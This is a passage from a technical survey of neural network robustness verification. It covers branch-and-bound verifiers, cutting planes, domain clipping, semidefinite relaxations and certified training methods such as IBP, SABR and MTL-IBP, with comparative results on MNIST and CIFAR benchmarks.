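| Split on the sign of x, old range for h, β = 0 | −1 |
| Split on the sign of x, old range for h, β = ½ | −0.5 |
| Split on the sign of x, new range for h | 0 |

A verifier that keeps the old range must also split h. Three of the four resulting combinations are possible and give 0. The fourth would require x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once, so the multipliers can push its bound up without limit, and the verifier discards it.

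### Why this suits graphics processors

Once the slopes and multipliers have values, computing a bound is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. All cases of one problem also share the same network weights, so a GPU can bound many of them in one batch. A linear programming solver is hard to spread over a GPU's thousands of cores because each candidate solution it computes depends on the previous one.

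Like the dual verifiers described earlier, β-CROWN can stop optimising at any point and keep a valid bound, so it needs only a few gradient steps for a case if the bound is already positive by then. The method loses little precision, because with the same neuron ranges, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the split constraints. Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programming on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems.

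The order of the splits also matters. One common rule, BaBSR, uses the existing bounds to estimate how much each split would help, then picks the split with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for each, and picks the best.

### The number of cases

Each split can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, or about 1.07 billion for 30 neurons. Zhou and colleagues report a proof with 1.1 billion cases for a neural network controlling a simulated quadrotor. They split the range of inputs rather than the neurons, and the proof took almost 22 hours.

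Faster hardware helps little, since doubling the speed only makes it possible to fully split one more neuron in the same time. Tjeng and colleagues counted 546 unstable neurons in an adversarially trained MNIST network, and splitting all of them could produce about 10¹⁶⁴ cases.

α,β-CROWN visits only a tiny fraction of the possible cases. It closes a case as soon as the bound is positive, which also settles every combination of states of the neurons not yet split. Whether a proof is feasible therefore depends on how tight the bounds are. If tighter bounds close every case ten splits earlier, the number of cases falls by a factor of about a thousand. For this reason, most work on branch and bound since 2021 has aimed to tighten the bounds for each case.

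### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Adding it to the relaxation removes those points.

One example is k-ReLU's joint constraint for the toy network, p + q ≤ x₁ + 1, where p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

GCP-CROWN adds such inequalities to linear bound propagation by giving each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. To bound p + q from above, the verifier bounds −p − q from below. It can add γ(p + q − x₁ − 1) for any γ ≥ 0, because the expression in brackets is never positive for the real network. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the upper bound on p + q falls from 3 to 2, the exact maximum. The GPU optimises γ along with the bound's other parameters, so no solver has to process the cut. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) describes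 the method as part of α,β-CROWN.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed integer programming solver, which produces them as a by-product of its search. GCP-CROWN then passes the cuts to the GPU. Branch and bound was meant to avoid this kind of solver, but GCP-CROWN does not need it to finish. If the solver finds no useful cut in time, the verifier continues without one.

BICCOS derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has ruled out adversarial examples in the case where neurons 1 and 3 are on and neuron 2 is off. Any adversarial example must then differ from this pattern in at least one of the three neurons. This constraint doesn't help on its own, because every other case in the search already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore checks whether the proof still works with some of the assumptions removed. If it works without the assumption on neuron 3, then any adversarial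 example has neuron 1 off or neuron 2 on. If a₁ and a₂ are 1 when their neurons are on and 0 when they are off, the cut is a₁ ≤ a₂. This cut also applies where neuron 3 is off, a part of the search the verifier may not have explored yet.

### Domain clipping

Clip-and-Verify deals with the fixed ranges directly. Each split on a hidden neuron implies a linear inequality on the input pixels, because the verifier already has linear bounds for that neuron. Zhou and colleagues use these inequalities in two ways.

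Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. If x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1] and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then x₁ must be at least 0, because x₂ is at most 1. The same holds for x₂, so the box becomes [0, 1] in both directions. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear formulas of all hidden neurons on the smaller box, without propagating bounds through the network again. For a neuron with input 2x₁ + x₂, the lower bound rises from −3 to 0. In one network of moderate size, this update took 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating all the bounds again could take 10 seconds.

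Complete clipping uses the inequality itself instead of the box around it. The smallest value of 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 is 1, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. With a single inequality, the algorithm finds this minimum by choosing one multiplier, and the best choice is always among a short list of values that it can sort. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. On the same task, the commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even with a limit of ten iterations, while the clipping procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU at similar accuracy.

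For y = g − 2h, either form of clipping uses the split x ≥ 0 to restrict the input to [0, 1], corrects the range of h and gives the exact bound of 0 after one split.

### What the additions gain

Zhou and colleagues ran all these methods on the same hardware. The table gives the percentage of inputs verified and, in brackets, the average seconds per verified input. The averages exclude time spent on inputs that stayed undecided. The first three rows are adversarially trained networks and the last four are competition benchmarks. The last column is an upper bound on the percentage any verifier could verify.

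| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 71.0 (4.3) | 71.5 (6.6) | 76.0 (6.9) | 76.0 (6.4) | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 2/255 | 45.5 (5.3) | 48.5 (4.8) | 48.5 (3.9) | 48.5 (3.1) | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, 2/255 | 47.0 (8.3) | 49.5 (12.2) | 51.0 (10.8) | 51.5 (7.7) | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 (29.4) | 83.3 (63.5) | 83.3 (31.7) | 90.0 (46.5) | 96.7 |
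| CIFAR-10, residual | 83.3 (9.2) | 87.5 (18.0) | 87.5 (16.7) | 88.9 (11.8) | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 (8.2) | – | 60.5 (8.8) | 65.5 (8.2) | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 (8.7) | – | 69.0 (9.7) | 72.0 (10.5) | 78.5 |

Outside oval22, which has only 30 inputs, cuts and clipping together gained 3 to 6 points over β-CROWN. That nearly closes the gap on the two smallest networks but leaves 13.5 points undecided on CNN-B-Adv and 18.5 on CIFAR-100. The CNN-B-Adv result is close to that of Hybrid MILP, which certified 51 of the first 100 images using a quite different method.

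Cuts and clipping seem to help on different networks. On CIFAR-100, clipping alone raised β-CROWN's verified share from 59.5 to 63.0 percent and made it faster, while BICCOS alone added one point. On the small CIFAR-10 network, clipping alone verified no more images but reduced the average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. On a small vision transformer, which uses attention layers instead of convolutions, clipping raised the verified share from 59 to 61 percent and halved the time.

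On a benchmark of networks used in database systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because each case took much longer.

### Writing the ReLU as a quadratic constraint

Semidefinite verifiers start from a different description of the ReLU. The output y equals ReLU(z) exactly when:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0

The equation requires y to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Only the equation is hard to handle, because it contains the products y² and yz.

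The verifier therefore introduces a new variable for each product of two pixel or neuron values and arranges these variables in a matrix, with an extra row and column for the values themselves. The equation y² − yz = 0 is linear in the matrix entries. If the entries really were products, the matrix would have rank 1, meaning that every row would be a multiple of a single row. Requiring rank 1 would make the problem exact but as hard as before. The semidefinite relaxation instead requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of pixel and neuron values, when computed from the entries, is never negative.

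This lets the verifier reason about several neurons at once. In the toy network, p² = p(x₁ + x₂) and q² = q(x₁ − x₂). Adding the two equations and rearranging gives:

(p + q − x₁)² + (p − q − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2

Both squares are nonnegative, so p + q ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. This is the best bound the semidefinite relaxation can give here. Separate triangles give a bound of 3, and the true maximum is 2. For a single neuron on [−1, 1], the semidefinite relaxation gives the same upper line as the triangle, so all of the improvement comes from the products that involve more than one neuron.

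The matrix also makes the method slow and memory-intensive. For an MNIST classifier with just 200 ReLUs, it has about a million entries, and the worst-case running time of standard solvers grows with the sixth power of the number of rows. For a network with a million neurons, the matrix alone would take up 8 terabytes.

### The low-rank method and its results on MNIST

*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023) avoids storing the full matrix by writing it as the product of a tall, narrow matrix and its transpose. The narrow matrix has at most 10 columns in the paper's experiments, which makes the number of variables roughly proportional to the number of neurons.

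This makes the problem nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, which does not certify robustness on its own. But the solver also returns multipliers, which give a valid lower bound on the margin wherever it stops. If the bound is poor, the same calculation gives a direction for continuing the search after adding a column. In theory, eliminating the remaining error can require a number of columns that grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

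They tested the method on networks from Salman and colleagues' study of the convex barrier, including network B, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was adversarially trained on MNIST. Their main experiment uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, 77.4 percent of 1,000 correctly classified images stayed correctly classified under a PGD attack. α,β-CROWN certified 67.2 percent with a limit of 300 seconds per image, and the version of the low-rank method with bounds on the hidden neurons certified 76.2 percent. The table also gives results for larger radii and for the ℓ∞ norm, with average seconds per image in brackets.

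| Norm and radius | Survived PGD (%) | Optimal triangle program | α,β-CROWN | Low-rank semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 77.4 | 20.9 (8) | 67.2 (24) | 76.2 (47) |
| ℓ2, 1.3 | 61.4 | 2.5 (10) | 39.9 (94) | 56.9 (38) |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.1 (11) | 24.8 (138) | 41.1 (56) |
| ℓ∞, 0.10 | 83.1 | 31.4 (16) | 79.1 (2) | 79.1 (87) |
| ℓ∞, 0.13 | 73.1 | 4.6 (17) | 67.3 (11) | 63.2 (102) |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 62.6 | 1.1 (15) | 53.5 (22) | 48.4 (127) |

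For this network, the relaxations are too loose. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, the triangle program left 56.5 percent of the images undecided, and the low-rank method proved 98 percent of those robust. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.10, Salman and colleagues' exact solver ran out of time on about 18 percent of the images in 2019. α,β-CROWN now leaves 4 percent undecided, taking two seconds per image.

However, the semidefinite method's advantage over branch and bound depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, α,β-CROWN did as well or better on this network and was 6 to 44 times faster. On the other two networks in the study, the semidefinite method certified the same number of images or up to 37 more out of 1,000, but again took far longer. The result of 76.2 against 67.2 percent is therefore weak evidence about the gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is measured under ℓ∞.

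*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why linear bound propagation loses precision under ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ2 perturbation set is a ball, but the method chooses its bounding lines for the smallest box around that ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times for MNIST's 784 pixels. Under ℓ∞, the perturbation set is already a box, so no precision is lost at this step.

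Depth is another obstacle. Chiu and Zhang found that their basic relaxation became loose at six hidden layers, and at nine it was looser than the triangle program. Adding bounds on the hidden neurons kept it tighter than the triangle program at every depth they tried. But they got those bounds by solving linear programs for each hidden neuron, the step that had already made the triangle program too slow for large networks.

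### Semidefinite bounds without the matrix

SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's linear bounds and uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve their constant terms. This adds one parameter per layer instead of a matrix.

On the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the function −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has a minimum of −√2, or about −1.41. Bound propagation encloses the disc in a square and obtains the linear lower bound −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, whose minimum over the disc is −1.71. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but raises the constant from −1 to −0.71, which brings the minimum to the exact value of −1.41. For a layer of n neurons centred at zero, SDP-CROWN can improve the constant by a factor of up to √n.

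Chiu and colleagues compared verifiers on 200 images per network. They first retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast its output can change as the input changes. The simplest way to use such a bound, "Lipschitz product", multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Upper bound from PGD | Lipschitz product | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Low-rank semidefinite |
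|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54.0 | 29.0 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 53.0 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 79.5 | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 59.5 | 33.0 | 3.0 | 49.5 | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 47.5 | 6.0 | 63.5 | too slow |

Earlier semidefinite methods become impractical above roughly 10,000 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network has about 65,000. On that network, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and BICCOS took 282. On the small fully connected network, SDP-CROWN lost much of the full relaxation's precision and did worse than BICCOS. The low-rank method certified nearly every image that survived the attack, but took about 18 minutes per image.

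The 63.5 percent on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable to the record of 35.84 percent, because the table's radius of 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance and the record's is an ℓ∞ distance. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can change each of the 3,072 pixel values by that amount, giving an ℓ2 distance about 55 times the table's radius.

Much of the certified accuracy on these networks also comes from how they were trained. On ConvLarge, the Lipschitz product alone certifies 47.5 percent of the images in about a second, without computing bounds for individual neurons. Branch and bound with cutting planes, which doesn't use the Lipschitz bound, certifies 6 percent.

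## The view that networks must be trained to be certifiable

Branch and bound proves or disproves robustness on most images when the network was trained using bounds on its outputs, but it certifies almost none on a CIFAR-10 network that had only adversarial training. Many researchers conclude that the way to close the gap is to change the network rather than the verifier. They think training should produce networks whose worst-case behaviour is easy to bound, so that a verifier can prove most of their robustness with a practical amount of compute.

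De Palma argues that verifiers can't certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite years of progress. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) goes further, arguing that certification is mainly useful as part of training and that working only on already trained networks is too narrow. De Palma's CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 support this position, since CNN7 networks reached 35.52 percent certified accuracy with CC-DIST, compared with about zero after adversarial training alone.

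### The IBP loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. Let mᵢ(x) be the margin by which the true class's score at image x exceeds the score of wrong class i. The cross-entropy loss is:

L(x) = ln(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ(x))), where the sum runs over the wrong classes

The loss L depends only on the margins and falls whenever a margin rises. To make the network robust, the developer wants to minimise the largest value of L over the perturbation set, but finding that value is as hard as exact verification.

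Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. Let bᵢ be a lower bound on the margin mᵢ over the whole perturbation set. No image in the set has a margin below bᵢ, so no image in the set has a loss above:

ln(1 + Σ e^(−bᵢ))

If the bounds come from interval bound propagation, this expression is the IBP loss. To compute it, one describes each layer's intervals by their centres c and radii r, starting with the image itself and ε. An affine layer with weights W and biases d turns these into Wc + d and |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. The subtraction of two scores becomes part of the last affine layer. If v is the true class's weights in that layer minus those of class i, and c and r describe the last hidden layer, then:

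bᵢ = v·c − |v|·r + (the true class's bias minus that of class i)

These steps have gradients almost everywhere, so the developer can train on the bounds with ordinary backpropagation.

Suppose there are two classes and the smallest margin in the perturbation set is 1, so the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. An attack that finds a margin of 1.2 gives a loss of 0.26. If the interval bound on the margin is −1, the IBP loss is 1.31. The network is robust at this image, but IBP training will keep changing the weights because the interval bound is not yet high enough to prove it.

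With random initial weights, the intervals can be so wide that training fails. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the first IBP method dealt with this by gradually raising ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss. Later methods shortened this phase with better initial weights and normalisation layers.

### Fewer unstable neurons and fewer cancelling paths

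The formula for bᵢ shows that training can lower the IBP loss by increasing the margin at the centre or by reducing the radii. Shrinking weights and switching neurons off both reduce the radii. For example, if a neuron's input ranges over [−3, 1], its output ranges over [0, 1]. Lowering its bias by 1 shifts the input range to [−4, 0], so the output is always 0. The neuron is then stable and adds no width to the next layer.

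This explains why a verifier has fewer neurons to relax or split after certified training. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only about 1 percent of neurons are unstable in the networks and at the radii this literature typically considers. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that certified training can reduce loss fragmentation, the break-up of the loss surface into many pieces as neurons switch on and off.

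IBP training also changes how the weights of successive layers combine. If an input affects an output through two paths that cancel, both paths still widen the output's interval, as described earlier. Removing them lowers the IBP loss without changing the score.

Mao and colleagues measure this effect with *propagation tightness*, τ, which is the width of the smallest box that contains the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. IBP is exact when τ = 1. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, each output's true radius is ε times a row sum of |W₂W₁|, and its IBP radius is ε times the corresponding row sum of |W₂||W₁|. In the earlier example with two layers of 100 units and weights of ±0.1, these radii were about 8r and 100r, so τ was about 0.08.

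IBP is exact for such a network only if, for every input and output, all the non-zero paths between them have the same sign. This is a severe restriction. Suppose every weight is non-zero and raising either x₁ or x₂ raises the first output. Then x₁ and x₂ must also push the second output in the same direction, so the two outputs can't be x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, one could choose only 19 of the 100 signs in W₂W₁ freely.

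For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues calculate τ separately for each image. They remove the neurons that are off for that image and treat the rest as linear, which is accurate for very small perturbations. On a small MNIST network, they compared the result with the exact value from a MILP solver. The average error was at most 0.5 percent for ε up to 0.05 and reached 2.2 percent at ε = 0.1.

### What tightness costs in accuracy

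Mao and colleagues compared five training methods on a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT is a certified training method that uses no interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds as a weak penalty, and SABR applies them to a small part of the perturbation set. Accuracies are in percent, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

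| Training | Standard, 2/255 | τ, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | τ, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2 | 0.001 | – | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

After adversarial training at 8/255, the intervals are about 140 times too wide. After IBP training they are 2 percent too wide, but standard accuracy is 27 points lower. At both radii, tighter intervals come with lower standard accuracy.

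At a radius of 2/255, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy although its intervals are 30 times too wide, but at 8/255 the two methods with nearly exact intervals do best. Mao and colleagues found the same change when they trained a smaller network at many radii. The very tight intervals from IBP lowered certified accuracy up to ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and raised it from 0.01 upwards. They conclude that robustness does not generally require such tight intervals.

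### The paradox of certified training

Developers who trained networks with tighter relaxations than IBP often got lower certified accuracy. This is surprising because IBP's intervals are so loose. A tighter relaxation could certify the same network with less distortion of the weights, and so preserve more accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) set out to explain the lower certified accuracy in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

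To measure the tightness of a relaxation, rather than of a network, they took one ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation could certify at each radius, and scored the relaxation by the area under its curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the same relaxation. In the table, hBox treats affine layers exactly but encloses each unstable neuron in an interval, and CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the final bound. The radii are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

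| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

IBP has the lowest tightness score and the highest certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues tested six combinations of network and dataset in all, and IBP had the highest certified accuracy in five. In the sixth, a network for clothing images, CROWN-IBP reached 41.1 percent and IBP 40.4 percent.

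Gradient descent must be failing to find good weights for hBox. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network, so with the same weights it can certify every image that IBP can. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, but gradient descent did worse. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the discontinuity and sensitivity of the loss.

A loss is discontinuous if a tiny change in a weight can make it jump. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1 for an input x in [−1, 1], where w is the only trainable weight. For w between −1 and 1, the network's true minimum is 1. CROWN picks the slope of its lower line by comparing the two ends of the neuron's range, [w − 1, w + 1]. For w below 0 it picks slope 0, which gives the exact bound of 1. Just above 0 it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w, almost 0. The gradient just below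 w = 0 is zero, so it does not reflect the drop.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by an amount δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), which is a ratio of two functions of δ, and each further layer combines many such ratios. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

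The explanation fits the table, since every relaxation except IBP has at least one of the two defects. But the relaxations also differ in other ways, so Jovanović and colleagues tested discontinuity more directly. They loosened IBP by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. They also made versions in which the amount of widening jumped up and down as the bounds changed. These versions were tighter than the fixed one because they widened the intervals less overall, and they differed from each other in the number of jumps.

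With a widening of up to 2, the fixed version certified 73.4 percent on MNIST. A version with few jumps certified 78.3 percent, so its tighter bounds outweighed the harm from the jumps. The result fell to 68.0 percent with 100 times as many jumps, 24.9 percent with 300 times as many, and 11.3 percent with 1,000 times as many, which is no better than giving the same answer for every image. When the widening was only 0.01, even the version with the most jumps did well. Jumps can therefore ruin training, but only if they are large and frequent enough.

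Removing the defects from existing relaxations proved difficult. For example, CROWN's bound no longer jumps at w = 0 if it always uses slope 1, but it then jumps where a neuron switches off. Jovanović and colleagues tried many such changes, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. An established workaround is to start training with CROWN-IBP bounds and gradually shift to plain IBP. This often works better than using IBP throughout.

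### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the optimiser's target and left the relaxation as it was. They replaced the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Averaging turns a jump in the loss into a slope that gradient descent can follow. Balauca and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on how fast the loss grows, the smoothed loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order. Too little noise leaves the bad local optima in place, and too much flattens the loss altogether.

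Their first algorithm, PGPE, needs no gradients. It evaluates the loss at pairs of weights, θ + e and θ − e, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. On a network with only three layers, PGPE reversed the usual ranking, and DeepPoly gave higher certified accuracy than IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at both the small and the large radius. But PGPE made IBP training worse, and at the large radii DeepPoly with PGPE still fell short of IBP with ordinary gradients, at 22.19 against 25.72 percent on CIFAR-10. Some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs.

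Their second algorithm, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights and is up to 40 times faster. Balauca and colleagues used it to train a five-layer CIFAR-10 network. They certified the networks from all the training methods with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. MTL-IBP combines an attack with interval bounds.

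| Training | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 45.36 | 29.12 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.81 | 29.62 |
| DeepPoly | 53.16 | – |
| DeepPoly with RGS | 54.91 | 25.25 |
| DeepPoly with RGS, starting from the IBP network | – | 29.25 |

At a radius of 2/255, DeepPoly beats IBP by almost 8 points even without smoothing, so the paradox does not hold for every network and radius. Smoothing adds 1.75 points and puts DeepPoly ahead of MTL-IBP. At 8/255, where the gap between certified and empirical accuracy is widest, smoothed DeepPoly scores 3.87 points lower than IBP. Starting from a network already trained with IBP avoids that loss but brings almost no improvement.

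Balauca and colleagues suspect that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, and that DeepPoly training does not constrain the weights enough to prevent this. Their view agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that high tightness helps only at larger radii. A rough loss surface therefore seems to explain part of the paradox, but at 8/255, IBP's heavy constraint on the weights may be necessary for the network to be provable at all.

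The reason RGS works is also in some doubt. The gradient is zero on both sides of a jump, so averaging gradients can miss it, and Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS is not guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss when the original loss is discontinuous. Its success may come more from escaping poor local optima. They could not test RGS on CNN7, the architecture behind the best certified results, because DeepPoly bounds would have taken too much computation to calculate at every training step.

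### Losses that mix attacks with intervals

The best certified results come from methods that reduce the influence of IBP by combining it with an attack. Melis and colleagues describe the main ones.

**SABR** computes intervals over a small box. The developer attacks the image, then places a box of radius sε around the result, where s is between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the perturbation set, the developer moves it inwards. The loss is:

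L_SABR = IBP loss over B(x_s, sε), where x_s is the centre of the small box

The loss is the ordinary IBP loss when s = 1 and the loss at the attacked image when s = 0. A smaller box gives narrower intervals, and the attack places it in a part of the perturbation set where the network is weak.

**TAPS** splits the network into a first part h and a second part g. It encloses the outputs of h in a box by IBP, then attacks g inside that box. In outline:

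L_TAPS = largest loss of g(z) that the attack finds for z in the IBP box around h's outputs

The box contains points that h can't produce, which makes the loss too high. The attack may partly cancel this error by missing the worst point in the box, which lowers the loss. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the full perturbation set.

**MTL-IBP** takes a weighted sum of the loss at the attacked image, L_adv, and the IBP loss:

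L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP

Here α is the weight on the intervals, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the slope in α-CROWN. The related method CC-IBP mixes the margins instead of the losses. It adds (1 − α) times each margin at the attacked image to α times that margin's interval bound, then applies the cross-entropy formula to the results.

SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are called expressive losses. Each has a setting, and as it rises from 0 to 1, the loss rises continuously from L_adv to L_IBP. De Palma considers the ability to choose any point between the two crucial to good results.

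**CC-DIST**, De Palma's method, adds a teacher to CC-IBP. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and the student learns to reproduce its features, the values just before the last affine layer. Let t be the teacher's features for the unmodified image and h(x_adv) the student's features for the attacked one. For each feature, De Palma forms two values:

p = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·(lower IBP bound on h)

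q = (1 − α)·h(x_adv) + α·(upper IBP bound on h)

The distillation loss R sums the larger of (p − t)² and (q − t)² over all features. The full loss is L_CC-IBP + βR, where β sets the teacher's influence. At α = 0, R measures the distance between the teacher's features and the student's features under attack. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on that distance over the whole perturbation set.

**AD-CERT** keeps the teacher and the intervals apart:

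L_AD-CERT = (1 − α)·KL(teacher at x₀ ‖ student at x_adv) + α·L_IBP

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities under attack are from the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image. Melis and colleagues proved that its gradient is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the true class's margin grows, however large the margin gets. If the teacher instead gives probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln 8, or about 2.1, and training doesn't push the margin higher. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

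They also removed the interval term to test which part of the teaching matters. At 8/255, a student that imitated the teacher only on unmodified images had higher standard accuracy than the teacher, but only 0.52 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 42.48 percent. A student trained on attacked images to match the teacher reached 41.64 percent. Robustness therefore does not pass from teacher to student unless training includes attacked images.

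### Why the loss need not be a valid bound

None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the earlier two-class example, the attack gave a loss of 0.26 and interval bounds gave 1.31. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives 0.27, which is below the true worst case of 0.31. SABR ignores almost all of the perturbation set.

The training loss can't produce a false certificate, because it only selects the weights and plays no part in the proof. After training, a verifier such as α,β-CROWN or OVAL analyses the network over the full perturbation set, using bounds that are valid for any weights. A poor training loss can yield a network that is not robust or is hard to certify, but the verifier will then find an adversarial example or leave the image undecided.

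Branch and bound also reduces how tight training has to make a network's bounds. Early developers certified their networks with the same intervals they trained on, so those intervals had to be tight. A branch-and-bound verifier can prove robustness from much looser starting bounds, so training only has to make them tight enough for the verifier to succeed. Tightening them further lowers accuracy with no benefit.

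In Balauca and colleagues' tests of a five-layer network at 2/255, a looser training loss let more images survive attack but left some that the verifier could not decide. After IBP training, 45.36 percent of the images survived and the verifier certified all of them. After training with the looser loss, MTL-IBP, 55.18 percent survived and the verifier certified 53.81 percent, leaving 1.37 percent undecided.

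### The weight on the intervals

Lowering the weight α raises standard and empirical accuracy, but it raises certified accuracy only up to a point, as the AD-CERT results on TinyImageNet showed earlier. At first, the verifier can still prove most of the new robustness. Once α is too low, the intervals have too little influence, branch and bound has too many cases to check, and certified accuracy collapses.

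The box size in SABR has a similar effect. On a CIFAR-10 CNN7 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that shrinking the box improved both standard and certified accuracy until its radius was 0.4 times the full radius. At that point propagation tightness fell below 0.5, and certified accuracy began to drop. In a separate experiment, the tightness of the trained network depended mainly on the box size and much less on ε.

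A weight as low as 0.01 on the IBP loss can still have a strong effect because the loss can be very large. If the interval bound on a margin is −500, the IBP loss is about 500. Multiplied by 0.01, it is still 5, many times larger than the loss at a typical attacked image. Training therefore reduces the widest intervals first, and their influence on training falls as they shrink.

Balauca and colleagues doubt that a milder constraint, such as a penalty on large weights, would be enough to replace the heavy interval weight used at 8/255, because the tuning of MTL-IBP in CTBench already included such a penalty. They speculate that some of the constraint IBP imposes at large radii is needed only to make the proof feasible, not for robustness.

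### Certified training used for empirical robustness

The low empirical accuracy of certified networks has led many researchers to treat certified and adversarial training as separate fields with opposed aims. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether certified training could also help networks withstand attacks when the goal is not to prove robustness.

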